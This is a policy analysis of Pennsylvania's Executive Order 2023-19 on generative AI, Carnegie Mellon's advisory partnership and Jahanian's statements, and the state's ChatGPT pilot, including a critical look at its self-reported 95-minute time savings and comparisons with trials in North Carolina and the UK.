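# Farnam Jahanian, Carnegie Mellon and Pennsylvania's policy on generative AI in state government

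## The 2023 executive order and Carnegie Mellon's place in it

On September 20, 2023, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2023-19 at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. The order governs how state agencies may use generative AI, which is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in data. The same day, Shapiro announced that CMU's Block Center for Technology and Society would advise the state on the technology.

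Farnam Jahanian, president of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private institution, hosted the event. Nuwer's *Farnam Jahanian* (2026) describes him as a computer scientist who has worked on computer systems, cybersecurity and technology policy, and who earlier led the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, a US federal agency that funds research. According to PAcast's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2023), the speakers also included Rayid Ghani, a CMU professor; the head of the Pittsburgh Technology Council; and two state officials, chief information officer Amaya Capellán and secretary of administration Neil Weaver. Weaver ran the Office of Administration, which was in charge of the state's personnel and information technology and was responsible for most of the work under the order.

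A Pennsylvania governor can issue an executive order without a vote of the legislature, but the order's effect depends on its legal basis. In *Shapp v. Butera* (1975), a ruling of the state's Commonwealth Court, Kramer distinguished ceremonial proclamations, directives to subordinate officials, and orders that carry out the constitution or a statute. Only the last kind has the force of law. An official who ignores a directive risks a reprimand, demotion or removal, but the governor cannot get a court to enforce the directive. Justice Todd, writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Markham v. Wolf* (2018), found these categories useful and added that an executive order that in essence creates law is unconstitutional, and that the governor who issued an order, or any successor, can repeal it.

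### Rules rather than a ban

In remarks printed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU*, Shapiro argued that people who use new technologies in their daily lives "expect government to adapt and improve" and also to set guard rails. He warned that states and countries with a complete ban on government use of AI would give up a chance to improve public services, according to North Penn Now's *Gov. Shapiro Creates AI Governing Board*. Jessop (2023) reported that he called the order "the most comprehensive" action by any state. That claim is hard to test. California's governor had signed his own AI order earlier in the month, and legislators in at least 25 states had introduced AI bills, according to a count that Fox News cited.

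He cited Maine as an example of the opposite course, grouping it with states that had moved to ban AI in government, according to WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station. That description was fair at the time but incomplete. MaineIT's *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023), issued on June 21 by the state's information technology office, prohibited executive agencies from adopting or using generative AI for at least six months, for any state business or on any device connected to the state network. The office cited privacy, security weaknesses, algorithmic bias and credible-seeming misinformation, and wanted time for a risk assessment. Agencies could apply for a waiver, and chatbots the office had already approved stayed in use.

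Maine extended the pause by three months, to about March 2024. The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy*, dated July 19, 2024, formally replaced the pause. Agencies may now use approved tools if a person vets the output before anyone acts on it and they disclose the use of AI in external documents.

So Maine also ended up allowing use under rules, and Pennsylvania was only months ahead. Pennsylvania's Office of Administration published a first policy for employees less than a week after the order was signed, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Building on Governor Shapiro’s Executive Order*. But the first state employees to receive ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's paid version for organisations, began using it only in March 2024, according to the Commonwealth's *Timeline of AI Milestones*. Maine's extended pause ended at about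 the same time.

### What the text requires

AGORA's *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) reproduces the order's eight sections in an unofficial copy. The order begins with definitions, which set its scope. "Agencies" means only those under the governor's jurisdiction. Generative AI means tools "that use predictive algorithms to create new content", from text and code to audio, video and simulations. A program that only scores benefit applications for signs of fraud creates no such content, so the definition probably excludes it. Section 3 reaches slightly further, requiring the Office of Administration to consider the order's values in all its work on technologies that enable automated decisions. "Bias" means erroneous or prejudiced assumptions in an AI process that may affect what it generates. "Adaptability" means that policy should keep pace with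 the technology, and "proportionality" means that the weight of the rules should match the users' needs or the risk.

Agencies must then "weigh" the design, development, purchase and deployment of generative AI on the basis of ten core values.

| Core value | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agencies; Office of Administration | Agencies confirm that the AI produces accurate, verifiable information; the Office writes policies for auditing outputs |
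| Adaptability | Agencies | Stay able and willing to recognise changing risks and opportunities |
| Employee empowerment | Agencies; Office of Administration | Agencies ensure that employees serve the public better and improve their own skills; the Office creates training |
| Equity and fairness | Agencies | Avoid unlawful discrimination and disparate impact; test for bias and protect against it |
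| Innovation | Agencies | Evaluate possible uses and present them to the Governing Board |
| Mission alignment | Agencies | Use generative AI in service of their core missions |
| Privacy | Agencies | Protect users' privacy rights; ensure that training and data entry comply with privacy law |
| Proportionality | Office of Administration | Write policies that fit the context and do not burden users or agencies needlessly |
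| Safety and security | Office of Administration | Lead work on standards that protect the data people give the state |
| Transparency | Agencies | Disclose the use of AI in public-facing services, and any bias testing |

The duty to "weigh" a project against a value is easy to meet, but the accuracy clause, read literally, is much harder, because chatbots sometimes state falsehoods and no agency could confirm every answer in advance. How much checking is enough depends on the auditing policies that the Office of Administration has to write. The innovation clause, by contrast, encourages the use of generative AI. Under it, Pennsylvania "should be a public sector leader" in using the technology, and agencies have to look for places to apply it.

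Section 6, which covers employees, requires the Office of Administration to convene a working group that includes Governing Board members. The group periodically recommends updates to the state's IT policies and, when an agency's leaders ask, guidelines for their staff. The Office must also give "comprehensive training and instruction" to employees who use the tools.

Some of what officials announced at the signing is not in the order itself. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order* promised knowledge certifications for employees and said that the Office would "explore" a two-year fellowship for graduates, but the order mentions neither. North Penn Now reported the fellowship as a firm plan and as part of the order. The order also gives little support to Weaver's assurance that generative AI would not replace employees. Its preamble declares that AI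 should never replace human creativity, moral judgment or lived experience, but no operative clause protects jobs.

### The Governing Board and the path of a request

Section 4 creates the Generative AI Governing Board, and section 5 fills its twelve seats with state officials or their designees. Five are senior aides to the governor: the chief of staff, the general counsel, the secretary of policy and planning, the director of digital strategy, and the chief transformation and opportunity officer. Another five are the secretary of administration and the state's chief officers for information, information security, data and privacy. The last two are the deputy secretary for procurement at the Department of General Services and the deputy secretary for workforce development at the Department of Labor and Industry.

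The board must meet monthly. The state promised a first meeting for the week after the signing, but its timeline puts that meeting in October. The secretary of administration chairs the board and also heads the Office of Administration, which receives the board's recommendations. This should make good advice easy to carry out, but it also means the board is not an outside check on the office.

Suppose, for example, that the agency that runs food assistance wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about who qualifies, which documents to send and when to expect a decision. Agency staff would assess the idea against the ten values and present it to the board.

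The board reviews the request for bias, security and fit with the values. The order prescribes no method, pass mark or deadline for this review. To check for bias, reviewers might, for example, ask the chatbot the same question in English and in Spanish, or with and without a mention of a disability, and compare the answers. To check security, they might trace what happens to the names and incomes that residents type in. The board then makes its recommendation. The order doesn't name the official who makes the final decision, though that official is most likely in the Office of Administration, which writes the IT policies. The state's later ChatGPT pilot followed a similar process, with the board recommending it and the Office leading it, according to Government Technology.

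If the project goes ahead, the agency has to buy the chatbot. The board works with the Department of General Services and the Office of Administration on recommendations for such purchases. These recommendations must outline "problems and opportunities rather than prescriptive solutions". A tender could, for example, describe long waits on the telephone line and let vendors propose a remedy. The recommendations must also balance public benefit against risk, assess the AI's sources for historical bias and keep the competition open to all vendors.

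The Office of Administration trains the employees who will work with the chatbot. Once residents can use it, the agency must disclose that they are dealing with AI and "what Bias testing was done, if any".

### How much force the order has

The words "if any" weaken the disclosure rule. The equity clause obliges agencies to test for bias, and the board's review also covers bias, but an agency that had run no tests could still satisfy the transparency clause by reporting none. That may be reasonable for minor uses, since an agency that uses AI to tidy the wording of a web page hardly needs a bias study, and the proportionality value favours lighter rules for lighter uses. But the order does not sort uses by risk, so "if any" applies to the benefits chatbot as well as the web page.

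The order's scope is also narrow. It covers agencies under the governor, which do not include the legislature, the courts or local governments. Shapiro left school policies to school leaders, and WESA reported that he told the audience it was not for him "to dictate to our schools what their policies should be". The order involves private companies only as suppliers or advisers.

Even where the order applies, Section 7 states that it creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the state. A resident whom the chatbot wrongly turned away could not sue over the accuracy value, and an employee could not sue for the promised training. Both would keep their rights under other laws, such as protection against discrimination.

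Shapiro also cited no particular statute, relying only on the constitution and unspecified "other laws", which makes the order look like a directive to subordinates in Kramer's scheme. Under the case law, neither its mandatory wording nor its publication gives it more force. The order uses "shall" throughout, whereas the 1971 order that Kramer examined was phrased as a request, but Todd found that an order in directive terms still created no enforceable duties. The board's duties now appear in the official state code, as the Pennsylvania Code's *Generative AI Governing Board responsibilities*. The 1971 order was in the same code, and Kramer compared the legal effect of its demand for financial statements to that of a governor's request for birthday greetings.

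The order relies on the governor's authority over the people who work for him, which is considerable because he can discipline or remove senior officials who disregard his instructions. It adds no penalties and doesn't require a public report of the board's recommendations. Under section 8, it stays in effect until a governor amends or rescinds it. In a 2026 release, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania still cited the order and the board as evidence of its commitment to employees.

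### Where Carnegie Mellon stands

The order does not name CMU or give any university a seat on the board, although North Penn Now reported Shapiro as saying that the members would include "experts in the field". Universities can take part only through one of the board's listed tasks, which is to engage experts from the private sector and "leading education institutions". These experts advise "as needed" on research goals, industry trends and best practices. The board therefore chooses whom to consult and when, and the listed subjects do not include individual agency requests such as the chatbot.

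CMU's role comes from a partnership that Shapiro announced alongside the order. The state said the partnership would "create opportunities" for it to draw on faculty expertise, receive advisory support for the board and collaborate on research. CMU called it a "new collaborative agreement" and described it in nearly the same terms. Neither announcement specified a budget, a duration or a list of tasks, and neither gave CMU the power to approve or block anything. The order gave Jahanian no office. He took part as the head of CMU and offered the state the university's expertise in his remarks.

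On October 20, 2023, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced a partnership with Pennsylvania State University similar to the one with Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Penn State's centre for industrial uses of AI would also advise the board. A year after the order, the Commonwealth reported in *One Year After Governor Shapiro Signed Executive Order* that CMU faculty had advised the board and worked to identify possible pilot projects. That account does not identify any recommendation that the board adopted because of them.

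## What Jahanian has said, and what the university has done

Jahanian has supported the partnership mostly by speaking in public, often on stage with Shapiro. CMU's faculty, staff and students have done the advising.

### His statements, 2023 to 2026

At the signing in September 2023, Jahanian praised Shapiro for recognising "the profound urgency that is defining this moment". He said that AI was transforming nearly every sector of the economy, including transportation, manufacturing, health care, agriculture and energy. He added that CMU had "a remarkable legacy of developing and using AI for good", and that its scientists worked in teams with humanists, artists and policymakers. In the remarks that Carnegie Mellon published, he did not mention the order's ten values or any particular use of AI by an agency.

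Four months later, Jahanian backed the governor on economic policy more broadly. In *Pennsylvania gets the critical economic plan we need*, he argued that a plan was the only ingredient of a strong economy the state had lacked, and that it now had one. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette published the piece on January 31, 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Jahanian spoke about AI several times in October 2024, when Pittsburgh held its first AI Horizons summit, an annual conference for technology companies, researchers and politicians. In a statement written before the summit for Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh's AI-Powered Renaissance*, he called AI "the single most significant intellectual development of our time". The same week he addressed the heads of the country's federally funded AI research institutes. He urged them to use AI "in an ethical and responsible way and make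 sure that society benefits", according to Carnegie Mellon's *AI Leadership Summit Explores How AI is Transforming Life*, and stressed the need for federal research money.

At the summit, Jahanian shared a stage with Shapiro and a Google executive. Shapiro talked about state employees, while Jahanian talked about everyday life, citing instant translation, transcription, navigation and "highly accurate medical diagnoses". He expected new markets and jobs to follow, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Horizons and Beyond*. TribLive reported that he also described how CMU researchers use AI to discover the shapes of proteins and invent new ones.

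His strongest statement about government came in March 2025, when Shapiro returned to CMU to announce the results of the state's ChatGPT pilot. Jahanian said the project underscored "the immense capacity and inevitable necessity of AI in helping governments" become more efficient, effective and responsive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* also quotes him as saying that scientists and engineers at CMU and OpenAI had shaped the project. A trial with 175 employees might show that they found a tool useful, but it could not establish that AI is a "necessity" for governments.

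In July 2025 CMU hosted a summit on energy and AI that US Senator David McCormick convened and President Donald Trump attended. Some people at the university objected, and Jahanian replied to them in a message that CMU published. He wrote that higher education "must be a convener" and that universities should welcome people they disagree with. The same day, he published an op-ed in the Post-Gazette on how the United States could keep its edge in AI and energy.

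At the second AI Horizons summit, in September 2025, Jahanian moderated a conversation between Shapiro and the heads of the bank BNY and the nuclear company Westinghouse. They discussed AI in government, its effects on workers and the role of public-private partnerships. He mostly asked the questions, and Public Source, a Pittsburgh newsroom, pictured him on the panel but quoted other speakers. His written statement, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Deploys the Future of AI* (2025), mentioned AI's "broad implications for our labor market, workforce and way of life" without describing any of them, then turned to the global race for AI talent. At a health technology summit the next month, covered in Carnegie Mellon's *Forging the Future*, he attributed Pittsburgh's revival to the alignment of government, business and universities.

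When Nuwer interviewed Jahanian for Scientific American in June 2026, Jahanian spoke about AI as a tool of scientific discovery. He said he wanted to "dramatically shorten the distance between discovery and impact" and warned that cuts to federal research funding threatened American science. The interview did not cover state policy on AI.

Speakers at the AI Horizons summit in September 2026 were less optimistic about AI than before. Crow (2026), in *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension*, reported that they brought up doom more than once and that Shapiro used his keynote to call for more regulation. WPXI's *‘I do have real concerns’* (2026) quotes Shapiro and industry figures but not Jahanian. As of late October, Carnegie Mellon's list of his press appearances had no entry for the summit. It is therefore unclear whether he shares the governor's new concerns.

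### A consistent but general position

Jahanian's position has hardly changed in three years. He holds that AI is transforming every sector, that government should adopt it responsibly, and that universities should supply the expertise. His wording has also stayed similar, though he has softened it a little. He called AI "the single most important intellectual development of our time" in March 2025, "perhaps" the most important that September, and "one of the most significant" in June 2026.

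In these remarks, Jahanian does not name any use that agencies should avoid, any test a system should pass before residents rely on it, or any harm officials should weigh against the benefits. He also does not define "responsible" or "ethical." His statements would encourage the food-assistance agency to go ahead with its benefits chatbot, but would not help its staff decide how many wrong answers to accept. He came closest to naming risks in his July 2025 message announcing more than two dozen faculty papers on AI and energy. He listed their subjects, including AI's fast-growing demand for power and the need for equitable and "ethically grounded" systems, and left the analysis to the faculty.

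This is partly because Jahanian spoke mostly at ceremonies or on short panels. CMU's communications staff chose most of the surviving quotations, so he may have said more on stage. A university president also speaks for professors who disagree with each other. But he can be specific when the university's interests are at stake. In 2025 CMU joined a lawsuit against cuts to federal research payments, and he signed a letter from college presidents that condemned "unprecedented government overreach". He has not taken as definite a stand on how a state should use AI.

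In autumn 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, gave Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a laboratory to help develop standards for AI.

### What Ghani and Kolter added

Rayid Ghani, who works on machine learning and public policy, was more specific about how to judge an AI system. At the 2023 signing he said that CMU applied AI accountably and in a way that "supports fair and equitable outcomes". A year later, at the meeting of AI institutes, he described projects that used AI to direct mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, and rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. In each case the model was "a little piece in the middle" that helped staff decide whom to help first and how urgently. For him, success meant that fewer people went back to jail or lost their homes, and the model's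 technical performance mattered much less.

An agency could apply Ghani's test directly. For the benefits chatbot, besides tracking questions answered or minutes saved, it would count how many eligible residents ended up receiving food assistance and check whether Spanish speakers or people with disabilities did worse than others. But Ghani's examples mostly involve software that ranks or predicts. The 2023 order's definition of generative AI probably excludes such software, so the order's main rules would not cover the uses his test suits best.

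On the closing panel of the 2024 AI Horizons summit, Zico Kolter, who heads CMU's Machine Learning Department, said he often favoured "legislation around specific use cases", such as health laws for AI in health, defence laws for AI in defence, and laws against digital abuse that target the abuse itself. Shapiro gave an example at the same event, a bill he was about to sign that created criminal penalties for AI-generated pornographic deepfakes.

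Unlike Kolter's approach, the order applies the same ten values to every use. When legislators write a rule for one use, they can spell out exactly what is forbidden, and the rule is easier to enforce. But they have to foresee the use, and a new one goes unregulated until they act. Kolter was talking about laws in general, not rules for state employees, so his remark is not a criticism of the order.

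Other experts at CMU are more cautious. At a campus summit in March 2025, Kolter argued on stage with his colleague Carol J. Smith, who compared the release of AI to letting unregulated microwaves into people's kitchens. Robinson-Johnson (2025) described the tension as "palpable" in *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI*. The state could evidently get quite different advice from CMU depending on whom it asked.

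### Workshops, meetings and a student project

The fullest list of CMU's work for the state comes from its Block Center for Technology and Society. The centre ran workshops for Governing Board members on the basics of AI, on privacy and security, and on governing AI through procurement, and faculty took questions. The procurement workshop may have been the most useful. The order provides no penalties, but the state buys its AI tools from companies, and a contract can require a vendor to protect data or allow testing. The centre has not said how many workshops it held or what the board did differently afterwards.

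Block Center staff also met every month with the state's director of emerging technologies. They planned activities, put officials in touch with CMU experts and discussed how to carry out the OpenAI pilot. The order did not guarantee the university this regular contact.

Six graduate students at CMU's Heinz College, its school of information systems and public policy, did the most concrete work. In a capstone project for the Office of Administration, they compared Pennsylvania's goals and procedures for generative AI with those of neighbouring states. They also built a tool to help state employees define a problem, find a suitable type of AI for it and propose new uses. Such a tool could improve the first step of a request, when agency staff have to explain why they want AI. CMU's accounts do not include the results of the comparison or indicate whether employees used the tool.

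In the same list, the Block Center proposed four further activities:

- a conference on AI readiness in Harrisburg, the state capital, lasting a day and a half;
- a toolkit combining the tools CMU has developed for organisations adopting AI;
- a trial of that toolkit on two or three problems in state government;
- an annual index comparing the use of AI in all 50 state governments.

A conference did take place, though in a different form. In their later accounts of the partnership, CMU and the state do not say that the toolkit, the trial or the index was finished, so these are best treated as proposals. The index would have been valuable beyond Pennsylvania. Officials there often describe the state as a national leader in AI, and a published comparison with stated criteria would have let others check that claim.

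### The 2025 conference and agreement

The conference, "Unlocking AI for Public Good", was a morning of talks in Pittsburgh, followed by lunch and a showcase of CMU's work. Jahanian was not on the programme. Theresa Mayer, CMU's vice president for research, opened it with Akbar Hossain, the state's secretary of policy and planning. Hossain and the two state officials who moderated the panels hold posts that carry seats on the Governing Board.

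According to Carnegie Mellon's *Unlocking AI for Public Good*, Ghani and two other professors said that AI has to fit a real problem and needs good data, clear procurement guidance and the involvement of the people it affects. Their panel also raised unequal access and the lack of transparent benchmarks, and discussed how AI might help mental health and homelessness services intervene earlier. A second panel asked for particular support for rural and underserved areas. Carnegie Mellon's *Heinz College and Block Center convene local leaders* quotes Lieutenant Governor Austin Davis as saying that the state "cannot do this work alone". These points are more practical than anything in Jahanian's speeches, but they were advice that no agency had to act on.

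At the event, the state announced a Cooperative Agreement for Artificial Intelligence Advising Services with CMU. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University* is undated, but it places the event in the same year as the March 2025 pilot results and "nearly two years" after the first partnership, which suggests the summer of 2025.

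The agreement is meant to expand the collaboration on AI "policy, strategy, and implementation". The word "implementation" suggests that CMU may help agencies deploy systems as well as advise the board. The state did not announce a price, a duration or a list of what CMU must deliver, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement obliges the university to do anything new or formalizes existing work.

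### Penn State and NVIDIA

The state has academic advisers besides CMU. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said that experts from Penn State's AI centre would advise the board on developing, buying and deploying generative AI and help find pilot projects. The arrangement was also meant to help the state adopt private-sector innovations and keep in regular contact with the centre's industry partners. A second adviser makes the state less dependent on CMU's views. But the centre exists to apply AI in industry and its partners develop the technology, so it is not an obvious source of scepticism about buying it.

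Separately, at the 2024 summit, Jahanian, Shapiro, University of Pittsburgh chancellor Joan Gabel and a vice president of the chipmaker NVIDIA launched what they called the first NVIDIA AI Tech Community. CMU leads one of its two research centres, for robotics, autonomy and AI, and the University of Pittsburgh leads the other, for AI and intelligent systems. The state said NVIDIA wanted to speed up the commercial use of research and would work with local start-ups, including Skild AI and Lovelace AI. Two CMU faculty members founded Skild, and a former dean of CMU's computer science school runs Lovelace.

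The Pittsburgh Business Times' *AI Horizons Pittsburgh Summit draws global experts to Bakery Square* described the document signed that day as a memorandum recognising NVIDIA's decision to invest in the region. The project is meant to promote economic development and does not involve advising the state on its own use of AI, but it gives CMU another partner that profits when more organisations adopt the technology.

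### Ties to OpenAI

Kolter's seat on the board of OpenAI, whose product the state was testing, is the tie most relevant to CMU's advice. He joined in August 2024, seven months after Shapiro launched the pilot, so the seat cannot explain why Pennsylvania chose ChatGPT. He held it for the rest of the pilot, while CMU was advising the state on it. Kolter would have had a conflict of interest if he had advised on the pilot himself, but neither CMU nor the state names him as an adviser on it, and the Block Center is not part of his department. He was, however, one of two professors who led CMU's 2025 papers on AI and energy, which the university wrote to inform national policy on a matter of great commercial interest to OpenAI.

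OpenAI also hires people from CMU. At the announcement of the pilot's results, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, joked that "every other researcher and engineer" at the company seemed to come from CMU. Some students in the room had already accepted jobs there. Jahanian gave CMU part of the credit for the pilot, so the university had its own reason to want it to look like a success.

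There is no evidence that any of these ties changed what CMU told the state. The Office of Administration, not CMU, gathered the employee feedback behind the pilot's results. After the trial, the state offered its workers Microsoft's Copilot Chat as well as ChatGPT. But the public record would be unlikely to reveal any influence. CMU and the state have described the subjects of the advice but not its content, and their accounts of the partnership mention no rules on conflicts of interest. Publishing the recommendations, including who wrote them and what ties the writers had to vendors, would let outsiders judge whether those ties affected the advice.

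## The ChatGPT pilot: design, results and limits

CMU's advice on the pilot remains unpublished, but the state published the results. The main account is the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT*, a slide report released in March 2025. It describes employees' experience with ChatGPT Enterprise in some detail, including the failures, but the evidence for its best-known figure, 95 minutes saved per day, is much weaker.

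### When it began and who took part

Accounts differ on when the pilot was announced and when it began. Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was announced from its campus in February 2024. But Shapiro announced it on January 9 and planned to start it that month, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot* (2024). Recruitment began in January, but the formal pilot ran from March 2024 to March 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania's Workforce with Generative AI* (2025), an entry for a technology award.

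The pilot involved 175 employees from 14 agencies, all volunteers. The state invited everyone in the Office of Administration by email, and organisers chose a first cohort with a range of job types. The remaining volunteers and staff from other agencies joined later in four more cohorts. The first phase lasted from March to May 2024 and the second from August 2024 to February 2025.

Of the 175 participants, 136 gave feedback, 56 in the first phase and 80 in the second. They received a survey every other week for about eight weeks and an exit survey in March 2025. The state collected 599 responses, or about four per person. Its researchers also held weekly focus groups and interviewed some first-phase participants one on one.

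Participants tended to be between 35 and 54 and to have a postgraduate degree, and nearly half (48%) had never used ChatGPT. They had plenty of help, including live onboarding, workshops led by OpenAI and weekly office hours. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office ruled out entering sensitive information and promised that no resident would interact with ChatGPT directly. The pilot therefore tested ChatGPT as an office assistant, and its results are weak evidence about a public chatbot such as the one for food assistance.

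### What employees did with it

Writing and editing accounted for 36% of participants' reported uses, research and exploring ideas for 27%, and summarising for 13%. Coding, spreadsheets, problem solving and images made up most of the rest. More than 85% of participants described their experience as somewhat or very positive. In the exit survey, they estimated that they used ChatGPT for an average of 35 minutes a day and that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day.

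The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania sorted participants into four types based on the same survey:

- **Sporadic, general users (48%)** turned to ChatGPT as needed, for no particular task.
- **Superusers (30%)** used it consistently for many tasks.
- **Specific, consistent users (18%)** relied on it for one or two tasks.
- **Nonusers (4%)** never started or gave up.

Each type included people with varied roles and education levels, so a manager could not have told from job titles who was likely to benefit.

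Technology vendors had to comply with 93 state IT policies that ran to more than 500 pages, and state employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. One participant asked it to draft a policy on privileged accounts from a federal security standard, compared the draft with the state's existing policy, and added some points that the existing policy lacked. A human resources employee built a custom version of ChatGPT that could check 3,600 position descriptions when someone asked how to classify a job.

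It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in such cases came from ChatGPT. At the results event, Shapiro said the pilot's successes included cutting the time to bring in a new employee from 90 days to 60, according to Pluribus News' *Shapiro highlights ChatGPT pilot project success*. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration gave a similar figure, 90 days to 58, but attributed the cut to a wider hiring initiative that ChatGPT "supported". Staff were also still rewriting the 34 policies when the report came out.

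### Where it failed

Some of the worst failures came in legal research. ChatGPT repeatedly gave one participant cases that seemed directly relevant but did not exist or did not contain the law it described. Rephrasing the questions did not help, and the legal answers were "almost never correct". Another participant found that ChatGPT had made up the years of experience lawyers needed for certain jobs. A third had to check every citation because some links were wrong or invented.

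ChatGPT also had trouble extracting text from PDFs, and one employee eventually did the task by hand. When another employee tried to make an avatar, ChatGPT kept adding a nose ring and once changed the person's gender.

When asked where ChatGPT had fallen short, participants most often named the ordinary tasks of writing, brainstorming and summarising, perhaps because they did those tasks most. The state published no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often a summary was wrong.

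Many participants were also unsure what they could enter into ChatGPT, and some held back as a result. The contract barred OpenAI from training its models on state data, and the state had issued guidance, yet one person was "not sure what I'm allowed to upload into the tool". The order's privacy value had not given these employees a rule they could apply.

Participants also used ChatGPT for fewer tasks than they expected. At the start they predicted six on average, but in the biweekly surveys they reported half as many. Some forgot to try it or were comfortable with their old routines. One employee with a sudden influx of work thought ChatGPT would probably help, but had no time to learn how.

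In May 2025 Harrison MacRae, the state's director of emerging technologies, publicly told legislators about ChatGPT's trouble with images, citations and PDFs, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee discusses Pennsylvania's AI Pilot Program*. OpenAI released updates that addressed some of the problems, but too late for most of the pilot. The results therefore describe the ChatGPT of 2024 and early 2025 and are a poor guide to the error rates of later models.

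### What the 95 minutes can show

Participants estimated the 95-minute saving themselves by imagining how long their work would have taken without ChatGPT, and the state did not time any tasks to check. The figure is decent evidence that many volunteers found the tool useful, but weak evidence of how many minutes they saved and no evidence of how much more work their agencies completed.

The 95-minute figure also covers only the days on which participants used ChatGPT, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's award entry. Shapiro left out that condition when he said, as Pluribus News reported, that participants had saved nearly eight hours a week. His figure is 95 minutes multiplied by five, which assumes that everyone used ChatGPT every working day. But almost half of the participants were sporadic users. Someone who used it two days a week would have saved just over three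 hours a week, even if the 95 minutes is right.

The average of 95 minutes saved is probably too high because it leaves out people who did not answer the survey. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania warned that 4% was likely an underestimate of nonusers, since employees who stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the survey. It did not state how many people answered the exit survey, but 39 of the 175 participants gave no feedback. If those 39 saved nothing and the other 136 saved 95 minutes each, the average for the whole group would be about 74 minutes.

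The pilot also had no comparison group. Participants attended workshops and regularly discussed how they worked, which might have made them more efficient even without ChatGPT. The state acknowledged that participants were not a representative sample and that their experiences were "not predictive for all Commonwealth employees".

Others often cited the number without these caveats. Government Technology's *Pennsylvania's GenAI Pilot* described the result as "demonstrable time savings". It also reported that ChatGPT cut working time to under 15 minutes in 58% of cases, but that figure covers only the uses participants found most helpful.

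In October 2024 Shapiro gave a higher figure of 105 minutes saved per day, and Carnegie Mellon University described the pilot as involving 150 employees. But according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Shapiro Administration Announces Agreement with InnovateUS to Train Commonwealth Employees*, the 105-minute figure came from about 50 human resources and IT employees in the first phase, who estimated how much time they had saved on the last day they used generative AI. Because the two figures cover different groups, the drop from 105 to 95 minutes does not mean that the benefits shrank over time.

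### Was it worth the money?

The state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support, according to Hakas's *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that's risky*. That is about $617 for each of the 175 participants.

If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40, a saving of 95 minutes a day is worth about $63, and the state recovers its $617 after about 10 days of use. If the true saving is a tenth as large, or 9.5 minutes, it is worth about $6.33 a day, and the state needs about 97 days of use to recover the money. That would still happen within the year for an employee who used ChatGPT every working day, but it would take almost two years for one who used it once a week.

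This calculation leaves out the time employees spent in training, focus groups and surveys. If each person spent ten hours on these, the cost rises by $400, and recovering it takes about 16 days in the first case and 161 in the second. The salaries of the staff who ran the pilot would raise the cost further.

It also leaves out the quality of the work. Clearer IT policies could be worth far more than the minutes saved in drafting them. An invented court case that a hurried lawyer missed could cost more than many licences. The saved time also doesn't reduce the payroll. Shapiro said that employees would spend the extra minutes on "really complex challenges", but the state has not published any measure of how they used the time.

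The state now pays $25 per user per month for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). At $40 an hour, saving about two minutes per working day would cover the cost of the licence alone. The case for giving licences to willing employees therefore does not depend on the 95-minute figure, which matters much more when officials use it to project gains across a workforce of about 80,000.

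### How other trials compare

North Carolina's treasury ran a similar trial with 36 employees in 2025. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 85% of participants described their experience as positive, the same share as in Pennsylvania, and that they estimated saving 30 to 60 minutes or more a day. Researchers at North Carolina Central University analysed the data, and North State Journal's *State treasurer shares report on OpenAI pilot program* (2025) called the study independent.

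But the trial adds little independent support for Pennsylvania's results. Like Pennsylvania's pilot, it relied on users' own estimates and had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledged the pilot as a model. Their report also attributes to a participant a sentence about a final product "more fitting for the target audience" that appears almost word for word in Pennsylvania's report.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade also tested Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Analysts then counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person did not use the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6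 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5 hours. Pennsylvania's report describes no such adjustment.

The department also timed six Copilot users and five non-users on set tasks. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
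| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, the data analysis result is a reason for caution about self-reports. Staff had reported saving time on such work, but in the timed test Copilot users were slower and less accurate. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this.

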